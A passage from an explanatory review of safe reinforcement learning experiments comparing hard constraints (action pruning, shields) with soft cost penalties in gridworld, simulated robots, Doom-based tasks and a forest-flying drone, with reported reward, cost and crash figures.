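Kwon and colleagues tested the rules in five environments. One is a gridworld in which the agent can't see the goal or the hazards and has to infer them from earlier attempts. In two others, simulated robots called Point and Car do the same with continuous movements. In the last two, HalfCheetah and Ant, running robots have to adapt to target speeds they did not encounter in training.

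Pruning and the soft rule led to similar rewards and costs in most environments. In the gridworld, pruning reduced the cost slightly but also reduced the reward. Pruning probably had little room to improve on the soft rule there, because the soft rule already gave most of the probability to low-cost actions.

HalfCheetah was the exception. Removal earned more reward than reweighting but also led to higher costs, even though it is the stricter rule. Kwon and colleagues report that the program's predictions of what would happen next were worst for this robot, with an error about five times as large as in any other environment. A small error can move an action across the hard limit, but it changes the soft weights only slightly. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by making the predictions better or worse.

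The experiment did not vary how rare danger was, and it measured average cost per episode instead of single catastrophes. The most relevant result for catastrophes is that the soft rule mostly stayed within its budget, except when the budget was so close to zero that even small errors could exceed it. Because the agent's network was fixed, the comparison also leaves out the effects on training that made such a difference in Pong.

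### When one mistake ends the episode

A designer might try to make a soft method strict by ending the episode at the first mistake. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested this in six first-person tasks based on the video game Doom. In its hard-constraint version, a violation either ends the episode or brings a severe penalty within the game. This is not pruning, because the agent can still take the dangerous actions. For example, an agent that steps on lava loses all its health, and one that carries too much weight drops all its weapons.

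The table shows the average reward for ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), which ignores costs, and for a version with a learned multiplier. The last column shows the second method's reward in the normal version of the tasks, which allows costs up to a budget.

| Task | PPO, hard constraint | Multiplier, hard constraint | Multiplier, cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect weapons without overloading | 13.97 | 0.01 | 7.51 |
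| Collect items without touching lava | 15.47 | 1.15 | 42.40 |
| Collect health items but not poison | 18.09 | 0.01 | 36.37 |
| Shoot enemies but not bystanders | 10.12 | 0.15 | 29.09 |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 38.40 | 194.40 | 147.24 |
| Blow up barrels without hurting anyone | 3.73 | 0.03 | 21.49 |

In five of the six tasks, the agent with the multiplier learned to do almost nothing, because acting was so likely to end badly that inaction was the best policy it could find. In the cave task, it learned to climb down carefully and earned far more than PPO, which jumped, hurt itself and ended the episode.

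Tomilin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with a generous cost budget and gradually reducing it to zero. Pruning would affect exploration differently, because it would block the step into the lava and let the agent keep collecting items. The results are therefore a warning about very harsh penalties. They also come from settings where danger is common, with lava covering 60% of the floor even on the easiest level.

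### Experiments that vary the amount of danger

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare pruning with a soft method while varying how rare danger is. A few studies vary the number of hazards, but only for one of the two methods.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a soft method to train a simulated robot with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hazards, keeping the same fixed multiplier each time. The robot moves to a series of goals and incurs costs when it enters a hazard. Its cost budget is 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

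| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the budget | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The cost of the worst episodes mostly rose with the number of hazards, but it exceeded the budget even with one. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but the other 6% raised the average cost of the worst tenth to 116. An average over all episodes could easily hide this.

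These numbers come from one training run per setting, so the odd result for two hazards may be chance. A larger multiplier might also have made the agent safer with only one hazard. A robot that exceeds its budget in 10% of episodes is still in far more danger than one that has a catastrophe once in 10,000 steps.

With many hazards, stronger soft constraints did not solve the problem either. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, including one that drew a quarter of its training examples from the steps with the highest safety cost. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had at least about five times the allowed safety cost. Soft methods did much better with simulated running robots that had to stay below a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming noticed that these robots often had episodes that were both safe and highly rewarded, while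 such episodes were rare or absent in the navigation tasks. The success of a soft method may therefore depend as much on how easily the agent finds safe, highly rewarded behaviour as on how common the hazards are.

The higher levels of the Doom tasks also contain more danger. In the task with health items, harmful items increase from 40 to 60 to 80 across the three levels, while small health items decrease from 30 to 20 to 10. An agent that received each cost as a negative reward scored 28.2 on the first level and almost nothing on the other two, where it stopped collecting items. The higher levels also sometimes go dark, so the extra hazards may not be the only cause of the drop.

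The nearest evidence for hard methods is *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), which tested a shield on a simulated drone that had learned to fly through forests by imitating an expert program. The shield stored obstacles the camera had detected in the last 15 seconds and corrected the drone's speed and direction when it came too close to one. Over 180 missions, the shield raised the success rate from 21% to 52% and cut crashes from 72% to 22%. The gain was largest in the densest forests, where success rose from 7% to 47%.

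With the shield, the share of missions that ran out of time also rose from 3% to 23%, so some of the drones that no longer crashed still did not arrive. The shield corrected actions instead of pruning them, and the drone did not learn by reinforcement. Lee also did not train a drone with a penalty for crashing, so the experiment can't show whether a soft method would have done worse than the shield in the dense forests or matched it in the sparse ones.
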